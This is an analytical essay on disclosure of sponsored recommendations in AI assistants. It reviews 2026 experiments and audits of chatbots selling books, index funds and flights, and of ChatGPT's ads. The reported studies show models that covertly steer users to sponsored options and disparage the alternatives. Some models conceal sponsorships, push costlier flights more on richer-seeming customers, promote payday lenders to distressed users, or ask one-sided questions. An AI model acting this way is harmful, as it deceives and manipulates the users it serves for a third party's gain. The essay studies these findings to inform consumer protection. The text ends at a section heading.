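When an assistant recommends products from a list, its provider can at least label the paid ones. For example, an assistant might show five hotels, mark one "Sponsored" and describe it more warmly than the rest. Google's AI Mode does something close to this when it shows a paid product among its recommendations, next to an explainer that Gemini wrote. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how people choose when they have been warned that a chatbot is promoting one option.

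### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test of a label. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, although nobody had paid to promote them.

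Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Whenever the chatbot searched the catalogue, it showed five books, one of them sponsored.

The chatbot came in four versions. The mildest showed the sponsored book first and used the catalogue's descriptions. Another had instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never mention the sponsorship. The labelled version pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and every sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. The last had instructions to push sponsored books without anyone noticing.

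| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

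Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the top spot on the search page made little or no difference. Moving from search to chat didn't matter much either. People chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot argued for them, and the increase was similar for all five models.

With the warning and the label, more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book.

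### How much the label might have helped

The label and warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The drop isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the label had no effect. The two shares have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points (a standard error measures how much a figure would typically vary from one sample to the next). The standard error of the difference between them is

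√(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points.

A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from a drop of 12.5 points to a rise of 1.1. It doesn't correct for the ten such comparisons Salvi and colleagues made, which raise the odds of a false positive. Their corrected interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

The researchers designed the experiments to detect differences of about 10 points. If the label's true effect were a drop of 5.7 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 38% of the time, even without the correction, so a modest benefit is quite possible.

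A large benefit from the label is much less likely. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 34.4 percentage points higher with the persuading chatbot than with the chatbot that only showed the book first. A label that lowers that share by 5.7 points removes about a sixth of the increase. A reduction of 12.5 points would remove a little over a third, and a reduction of 15.2 points would still leave more than half.

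The interval also doesn't account for the difference in timing between the two groups. The unlabelled version ran from 19 to 26 January 2026 and the labelled one from 9 to 11 February, just as ChatGPT's first ads appeared. If the news made people warier of chatbots that sell things, the label may have caused less of the drop than the comparison suggests. And because the warning and the label always appeared together, we can't tell what effect either would have alone.

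### Talking down the alternatives

The chatbots' tactics suggest one reason the label did so little. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to code how the chatbots described each book, after checking the method against human coders. The persuading chatbot without the label praised nearly every sponsored book effusively but rarely did so for the others. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to tell readers that a sponsored book suited their particular tastes.

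The chatbots also presented the four unsponsored books less favourably. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat, perfunctory description. These two tactics predicted whether readers chose the sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to readers who were easier to persuade.

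A label on the sponsored book does not correct this. Suppose an honest assistant would score a chain's hotel 7 out of 10 for a traveller and a rival hotel 8, but a persuading assistant makes the chain's hotel sound like an 8 and the rival like a 6. The traveller sees "Sponsored" on the chain's hotel and correctly takes off one point. They still book it, at 7 against 6, because the label gives them no reason to add back the two points the rival lost.

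In the labelled version, the chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. That reading made some sense on the restaurant app, but here the software had picked the sponsored books at random, so the label carried no information about quality.

Otherwise the label hardly changed the chatbots' behaviour. They described sponsored books at greater length than the others, by 67 words without the label and 64 with it. Human advisers often exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, but the chatbots showed no sign of this. The test was weak, though, because the instructions already demanded strong persuasion in both versions, and nobody had trained the models on sales, so they had no chance to learn to persuade harder when a label was present.

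The covert chatbots had to keep their descriptions to similar lengths, and they mostly stopped neglecting the other books. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book was 20.5 percentage points lower than with the openly pushy, unlabelled chatbots, a much larger reduction than the label achieved. Readers were therefore more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot pushed it hard under a label than when it pushed it gently in secret. Covert promotion still raised the share by 13.8 points over neutral placement, and hardly any readers could tell which books the chatbot favoured.

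### What readers noticed and what they kept

The detection figures require careful interpretation. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books the chatbot seemed to favour. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

On this measure, accuracy rose from 17.9% without the label to 35.1% with it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three participants couldn't identify the promoted books even when they were labelled. The survey question doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a reader who saw "Sponsored" on a book, and had been told to expect it, might reasonably not call it bias. Among the 40% who did report bias, 87% of the books they picked were in fact promoted. The experiment doesn't show how many people saw the label,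 so we can't tell whether it failed because readers missed it or because they saw it and followed the chatbot anyway.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. Afterwards the researchers told them about the persuasion, identified the sponsored books, and let them choose again.

| What participants used | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning of the promotion |
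|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The differences in the first column could easily be due to chance. Still, people whom a chatbot had persuaded to choose a book didn't give it up more readily than people who had chosen without persuasion. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It is also some evidence that the steering did little harm, at least as the readers themselves judged it.

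However, books aren't a good way to measure harm. Every title in the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, and the sponsored one was picked at random from five that matched the request, so on average it should have been about as good as the rest. The stakes were also low, since about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the books cost $7.40 on average.

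In the second column, about 5% of all participants in the labelled group gave up their book once they learned of the promotion, almost the same as in the group without a label. This is puzzling because the labelled group had supposedly known all along that the book was sponsored. Some may never have noticed the "Sponsored" label. Others may have understood from it that the book was sponsored, but learned only in the debriefing that the chatbot had been trying to talk them into choosing it.

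Satisfaction surveys wouldn't have revealed that the persuasive chatbot was steering participants. They rated their experience with the neutral chatbot and the unlabelled persuasive chatbot equally, at 4.16 out of 5.

These experiments apply best to assistants that write about sponsored products in their own answers. They didn't test a separate, labelled ad beside an unbiased answer, which is what OpenAI says ChatGPT offers. In the closest version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first and described it neutrally, but didn't label it.

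### A fund that is always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured harm directly by giving people a dominated option. In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees, so the fund with the higher fees was always the worse choice.

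Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. For someone who invested all 100 units, the comparison is

A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18.

Growth in the index multiplies both figures equally, so B pays more whatever the market does. For someone who invested 45 units, A pays more, at 39.13 compared with 37.83. B becomes the better choice between 66 and 67 units. Because investors fixed their amount before they saw the exact fees, the researchers knew which provider was better for each person.

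Investors could then ask for advice. One group got a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had secret instructions to steer them subtly towards a randomly chosen provider. A second group got much the same chatbot, but as a service from their bank, and the investors' instructions disclosed that the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Two more groups got human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked a particular provider. These investors also knew that the adviser's bonus depended on their choice.

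| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot with no disclosed interest raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If it promotes each fund half the time, as in this experiment, its users choose the better fund slightly less often than people who get no advice.

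Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosure raised the share of good choices by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 4.0), with a rough 95% interval from a 7-point fall to a 9-point rise. As in the book experiments, a modest benefit is possible, but even a 9-point rise would undo less than a third of the damage done by the promotion.

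Disclosure didn't deter people from taking good advice either. When the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund, 90.0% of investors chose it. This differs from the experiments with human advisers in which people turned down good advice after learning of a bonus. If the result holds up, disclosure by a chatbot may harm users less than those experiments suggest.

But the disclosure was vague. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it or how large it was. The comprehension questions didn't cover the bonus, so some investors may have missed or forgotten it. Greubel and colleagues also told investors about the bank's interest and its role as provider at the same time. A bank's name may make advice on funds sound more expert, which could have offset some of the extra suspicion.

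A more specific disclosure might work better. For example, a bank could write "we earn more if you choose provider A" beside the recommendation. A similar disclosure helped clients judge their advisers in Sah and Feiler's experiment.

The financial stakes were also tiny. With the index's average growth, an investor who put in all 100 units and chose the worse fund lost only about 22 units, or 6 pence, which may have been too little to justify checking the chatbot's arithmetic. The same mistake would matter much more in real life, because 2.2% of a £100,000 retirement fund is £2,200.

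### Who got hurt and why the chatbot was so effective

The chatbot did the most harm to the investors who were most likely to choose well without advice. Among those for whom B was the better choice, 87.7% picked it without advice, perhaps because many looked for the lower percentage fee. When a chatbot promoted A, the share fell to about 48%, with or without disclosure. With an ordinary human adviser, it fell only to 70.5%.

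By contrast, the promotion helped investors who needed A. Only 28.1% of them found it on their own, compared with 74% to 86% when a chatbot promoted it. For these investors, good advice from a bank with a disclosed interest was much better than no advice. A warning that scared them away from the chatbot altogether would have left most of them in the worse fund.

The chatbot was more persuasive than ordinary participants, whether promoting the better fund or the worse one. Financial professionals came closer to matching the chatbot, especially when they promoted the worse fund, but only 200 investors received their advice, so that comparison is less certain.

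Social pressure can't easily explain why investors followed the chatbot's advice more than human advice, because they should have felt more pressure from a human who stood to gain £2.50. Long conversations don't explain the difference either, since investors most often sent just one message and the chatbot's instructions limited each reply to three short sentences.

The quality of the argument may explain more of the gap in success. When Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the conversations for persuasiveness without identifying the adviser, the chatbots scored 6.2 out of 9 on average and the humans 4.7. These ratings accounted for much of the gap. GPT-5 mini was partly rating its own work and may be biased toward its own style, but ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

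Investors were slightly less satisfied with bad advice than with good advice. With the neutral chatbot, average satisfaction was 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A provider that tracked only satisfaction scores would see a small drop while most users picked a fund that was certain to pay less.

### Warnings about what the chatbot does

If the label "Sponsored" gives users too little information, a warning could describe the chatbot's behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery. The chatbot had no sponsor, so the study did not test conflict-of-interest disclosure, but the problem is similar because users had to resist one-sided advice after a warning.

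In the preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second group's added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The fourth group saw no banner.

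The basic AI notice had no measurable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not change how understood and cared for people felt.

The warnings didn't reliably change people's views of their own conflict. People remained about as convinced that they had been right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such warnings give a false sense of protection, since users become more sceptical of the chatbot but are no less influenced by it.

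The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The explicit warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, but only the effect on objectivity was significant. The researchers had said in advance that they would count an effect as negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the belief in being right, the intervals for the explicit warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by that standard. The longest warning's effect on willingness to make amends did qualify as negligible.

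So a warning that names the behaviour may help slightly more than the title suggests, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a large effect. The researchers also cite work on political discussions in which warnings didn't stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident.

### When a profit motive lowers the price

More encouragingly, Farmer and Harding (2026) found that explicit signals of a profit motive can lower what people are willing to pay for a product that an AI recommends, relative to one that a human recommends. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a review of research on AI sales agents, reports this finding. Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers.

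This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments on books and funds. A label that makes a product slightly less appealing can lower the amount people will pay for it, but it changes their choice between two products only if they come to prefer the other one. Suppose a traveller values the chain's hotel at $120 after the assistant's pitch and the rival at $100. If a label lowers the first figure to $110, the traveller will still book the chain's hotel when both rooms cost the same. Disclosure may therefore protect people from overpaying more easily than it protects them from choosing the wrong product.

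A lower price doesn't always protect the traveller, though. If the chain's hotel really is worth $120 to them, the discount could lead them to turn down a good room at $115.

### An ad beside an unchanged answer

OpenAI describes a kind of advertising that leaves the answer itself unchanged. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to such ads by inserting a short ad into each answer in 258 conversations with AI models, without changing the rest. The ad appeared before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, either with or without a "Sponsored" label. People then compared pairs of placements and said which they preferred, which was more natural and which ad they would sooner click if they had to click one. They also answered three other questions. This produced 18,576 judgements.

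People liked the ad best late in the answer when it had no label, and after the answer when it had one. The study's preference scores add up to 1 across the four positions, so a score of 0.25 means no preference for or against that position.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, with label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
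| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

The label also brought the interests of users and advertisers closer together. Without it, readers most preferred ads placed late in an answer, but these scored only 0.199 for clicks, compared with 0.325 for ads at the end, so a provider would have to trade reader preference against clicks. With the label, ads at the end scored highest on both.

Disclosure may therefore have a benefit that experiments on individual choices would miss. Requiring labels could give providers a reason to move ads from inside the answer to below it, where users can more easily tell the two apart. ChatGPT's original ads already appeared below the answer. This inference doesn't extend to providers that change the answer itself, because Ai and colleagues kept every answer fixed.

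The benchmark measures what people say they like. Nobody bought anything, and the judges compared labelled ads only with other labelled ads, so the results don't show whether a label reduces clicks or leads to better purchases. People may also like an ad more because they barely notice it. In an experiment with 179 participants, *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that people struggled to spot personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and even preferred answers with hidden ads.

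The participants in that experiment also tried to change their ad settings by typing requests to the chatbot instead of clicking on the advertising disclosure. Users of an ordinary website can't do this. If people handle ads in real assistants this way, a label will be only part of the disclosure they get, and how well they are informed will depend heavily on how truthfully the assistant answers questions about its advertising.

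## Tests of models and observation of live products

When a payment influences an assistant's answer, the user may find out only if the model mentions it. In 2026, several research groups gave models a reason to favour sponsors and examined what the models told customers. Others studied the ads in ChatGPT, where nobody outside OpenAI can check what influences the answers.

### Booking a flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on an imaginary flight-booking site. The site earned a commission when customers bought tickets from a few partner airlines. The researchers used each model's system prompt, standing instructions that the customer doesn't see, to suggest that it prioritise those airlines. Because this was only a suggestion, a model could put the customer first without disobeying.

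The customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from. They were similar, but the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's general bias for or against an airline couldn't explain the results.

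Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. Models recommended the flight more often to customers who seemed richer, averaging 64% when the customer's message suggested a privileged background and 49% when it suggested a disadvantaged one. Travellers who all see the same label can't learn from it that the bias depends on their apparent income.

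Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests usually reduced the bias but often didn't remove it. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the instruction increased the bias in most cases, often raising the share of sponsored recommendations above 90%. A provider therefore can't assume that such an instruction works until it has tested it.

### Whether the models mentioned the sponsor

In a second experiment, the customer asked the model to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial.

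When models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They left out the price 21% of the time, and the models with the highest rates of leaving it out were mostly older or weaker. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stopovers.

The table shows a leading model from each of five developers. The first column of figures comes from the first experiment. The other two come from the second experiment and include only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight. Their ranges cover the different customers and reasoning settings.

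| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Made the sponsored alternative sound better | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 favoured sponsors least and almost never made their flights sound better, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed it most often but also pushed sponsored flights hardest, so a regulator who ranked these five models by disclosure rate would put Grok first. Perhaps a model that describes both flights neutrally is less likely to treat the sponsorship as something the customer needs to know. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit this pattern, since it usually left out both the sponsorship and the price.

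These figures describe what models do by default. A provider could instruct its model to disclose or, more reliably, have the app add a label regardless of what the model writes.

Developers have since replaced all five models in the table, and by the autumn researchers were using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Newer models won't necessarily behave better. In the flight experiment, larger models favoured the customer more in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families but less in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

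### A short request that nearly removed the bias

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. In the second experiment, when the models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they left out the sponsorship about 70% of the time.

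That last figure is close to the original 65%, but both studies relied on GPT-4o to judge whether an answer disclosed the sponsorship, and the result depends on the judge. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 answers to different judges, GPT-4o counted 33% as concealing the sponsorship and another model counted only 5%. Both percentages are shares of all the answers, including those that never raised the sponsored flight. By the second judge's count, most answers that raised the flight did disclose the sponsorship. In an early version of the replication, the judge could also read the models' private reasoning. It treated the word "sponsoring" there as a disclosure to the customer, so the measured concealment rate was 3%. Having people read a sample of the answers could help establish how often the models conceal the sponsorship.

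The evidence that models favour sponsors is stronger, because GPT-4o was the strictest of the three judges on that question. Based on the other two judges' ratings, the rate at which open models favoured sponsors was 65% and 71%.

Maier and colleagues also varied the commission and the customer's wealth in tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%. If an assistant recommends sponsored products as often for a 1% commission as for 20%, its advice won't improve when disclosure lowers commissions, as it does in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. An assistant trained on revenue data might respond to the commission more than one that only read about it in a prompt.

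The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message and measured how often the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the customer | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
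| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most effective request asked for a table and also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, though the paper's title credits the table. With the open models, asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a clear criterion, which is easy when two flights differ mainly in price. A traveller choosing a hotel also cares about noise and location, so asking for the cheapest could get them a worse hotel than the sponsored one. A neutral table might still help them, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

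Customers also need a reason to make such a request, and a disclosure could give them one. A traveller who learns that airlines pay the booking site could ask for a comparison instead of trying to work out how much to distrust the advice. Researchers could test this by adding a suggestion to the label, such as "ask to see all flights by price", and counting how many people follow it.

### The exception for harmful products

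Maier and colleagues don't expect comparison tables to protect people from harmful products. They base this on another of the original experiments, in which a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Wu and colleagues tested ten models this way. Nine suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1%.

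In the replication, the open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in 200 of 200. These counts include any answer that named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against these loans. The researchers inspected 30 answers and estimated that such errors affected fewer than 2%. Thirty answers are too few to establish a rate that low, but even if a tenth of the counted answers were warnings, the open models would have promoted the lenders in about 86% of trials.

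Maier and colleagues argue that someone in urgent need of money isn't in a position to shop around. They tested the table only on flights, so their claim about borrowers is a plausible but untested prediction. The best choice for that user may be not to borrow, and neither a table of lenders nor a "Sponsored" label beside a lender's name would show that option.

### Labels that disappear between systems

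An assistant that arranges travel may get its information from other companies' software. A common way to do this is through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents call outside tools such as a hotel search. If the tool's operator earns a commission on some hotels, the traveller learns of it only when the tool discloses the commission to the agent and the agent's model repeats the disclosure in its answer.

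In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined the first of these links in November. They found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers, or 0.57%, so this kind of advertising is still rare. They then checked 6,499 ads that 226 of the servers returned.

| Information that came with the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
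| Explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Reason for showing the ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Many of these ads are affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if the user buys something. An affiliate link creates a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that money influenced the recommendation, because the operator may have chosen the results on merit and only then added its own code to the links. Many tools changed their ads to suit the topic of a query or the user's intention to buy, but not their disclosures. About 65% of the links concealed where they led.

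Pouryousef and colleagues didn't measure how many labels reach the user. In the original flight experiment, GPT-4o judged that models mentioned sponsors 35% of the time. If models repeat tools' labels at the same rate, and tools label 9.3% of ads, only about 3% of ads would reach the user with a label. This estimate is rough, and the true share could be very different, because the models in that experiment had instructions to favour sponsors, which an agent that works for the user normally doesn't have.

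A label can also affect the agent. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to select an item labelled "Sponsored", although the effect was weaker when the agents were told they were acting for a booking platform. An agent that avoids every labelled hotel will sometimes miss the best one, just as a person who distrusts all conflicted advice will sometimes reject good advice.

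The researchers propose that tools send the disclosure in a standard format alongside each ad, so that labels don't get lost. The app could then show the disclosure to the user regardless of what the model writes.

### Steering through questions

An assistant can also influence users through the questions it asks, which labels on products would not disclose. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this kind of influence in September with simulated shoppers. GPT-6 Sol asked each shopper one question about their preferences. A separate recommender then used the answer to choose a product, without knowing which product had a sponsor.

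In one example, a shopper chooses between two pairs of headphones at similar prices. Pair A scores 4 out of 10 for comfort and pair B scores 10. On another feature, A scores 9 and B scores 4. They score the same for battery life. If B's maker is the sponsor, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

Suppose two shoppers care little about battery life. The first cares mostly about comfort, and the second mostly about the feature on which A is strong. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and both get B. B is the right choice for the first shopper, with a value of 0.80 on Li's scale compared with only 0.53 for A. The second shopper would be better off with A, at 0.76 compared with about 0.53 for B, but the assistant never asked about the feature that mattered most to that shopper.

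Li compared three instructions in 40 cases. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 cases, and that product was the best choice each time. A mild instruction, which mentioned that the platform benefited from one product but asked the model to remain helpful, did not change the choices. The third instruction told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. The recommender then chose the sponsored product in 28 cases, and all 12 extra choices left the shopper worse off.

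The test is small, its shoppers and their preferences are invented, and the harm appeared only when the instruction explicitly described the tactic. It is not evidence that any real assistant steers shoppers this way. But a provider that did could truthfully state that advertisers had no influence on the recommender. Checking the final answers wouldn't reveal much either. A model that judged 20 of the steered conversations rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said. It identified the one-sided questions only when it assessed the questions themselves.

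### The first audit of ChatGPT's ads

The most detailed outside evidence on ChatGPT's actual ads is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit that Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups. The accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, or nearly three ads per 100 conversations.

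The auditors found the ads clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. Spotting the advertising was therefore much easier than in the book experiment. But the layout can't show whether advertising changed the answers.

Lower-income accounts were more likely to see ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds to

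0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the richer account would see ads a little more than a third as often, if the pattern held across the whole range. The audit can't explain the pattern, which could come from the advertisers' targeting or from differences in the simulated conversations. It found no significant link with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

The gap may be wider among real users, because people with more money can pay for a tier without ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), by three of the auditors, examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. If the pattern holds for real users, the people who can least afford a bad purchase depend most on the label. In the flight experiment, by contrast, models pushed the sponsored option harder on customers who seemed rich.

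Ads are much more common when people ask about things to buy. SE Ranking, a search marketing company, found that ChatGPT showed ads on one in four commercial queries (*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). According to Kitson (2026), the count covered 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, and Google's AI Mode showed ads about as often (*ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). Some topics attract many more ads. In September, Southern (2026) reported that ads appeared in 47% of video gaming chats, based on data from US desktop users (*ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*).

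About one in seven ads that SE Ranking collected was no closer to the user's question than an ad picked at random. An ad label in ChatGPT is therefore probably a weaker sign of quality than it was on the restaurant app. ChatGPT's ads also appeared alone, although OpenAI was testing placements with several advertisers.

### Changes since the launch

Any audit of ChatGPT's ads goes out of date quickly because OpenAI keeps changing them. By late June, for example, it had made a minor change to the ads' label, from "Sponsored" to "Ad".

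The changes to OpenAI's rules on ad topics may matter more, because bad choices about health and money can do serious harm. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads by 12 August, and that it had made four changes to the rules since March. The new permission doesn't necessarily reverse the original rule, because OpenAI could allow a health company to advertise and still keep that company's ads away from conversations about illness.

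The position of the ads is changing too. In October, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt. Users would see these ads before the answer, the placement that people liked least in Ai and colleagues' comparison.

OpenAI's ad selection also limits what a label can explain. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that, before the auction, a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation. An ad for a family hotel might appear because the traveller mentioned their children ten minutes earlier. The label "Ad" shows that the hotel paid, but not why the traveller is seeing the ad.

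### Trust and independence

OpenAI said in March that ads hadn't affected its measures of consumer trust. That could be consistent with opinion surveys finding that most people expect ads to lower their trust. People asked to imagine ads may overestimate how much they'll mind, or they may trust the assistant less but keep using it because it is useful. A company's figures can also overstate trust if the people most bothered by ads have already left.

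Neither kind of evidence shows whether users are right to trust the assistant. That depends on whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising, as OpenAI promises, and outsiders can't see this. A single answer isn't enough to tell, because a biased answer in the flight experiment could get every fact right and never mention the sponsor.

Auditors could learn more by comparing many answers from accounts with and without ads. Free users can opt out of ads, so an auditor could ask the same hotel question from both groups of accounts. If ChatGPT recommended a particular chain in 30% of answers to accounts without ads, the auditor would need about 1,400 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% at the conventional significance threshold. Detecting a rise to 31% would take about 33,000 from each. The August audit ran more than 127,000 conversations, so a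 test of this size is feasible for at least a few questions.

If the two sets of answers matched, that would be good evidence that ads don't influence answers while ChatGPT is writing them. It wouldn't rule out an earlier influence, because if OpenAI had trained the model in a way that favoured advertisers, accounts without ads would get the same biased answers. Qiu and Mei's proposed measure of commercial influence requires a comparison with a version of the system without any such change, which outsiders can't run.

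An auditor could also track how often ChatGPT recommends a hotel chain before and after the chain starts to advertise. This might reveal some effects of training, but chains often advertise when they have opened new hotels or cut their prices, and those changes could affect an honest answer too. The comparison would also miss a bias that favours no particular advertiser, such as answers that leave travellers still looking and so more likely to click on an ad.

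The August audit gives no reason to think that OpenAI has broken its promise. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is sceptical of the company's assurances because technology companies have often put advertising revenue ahead of ethics. That history is a good reason to check, but it isn't evidence about ChatGPT's answers. A proper check would require access to the model's instructions, its training objectives and a version without changes made for advertising, which only OpenAI can grant.

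## What happened when finance and medicine banned or separated conflicted advice

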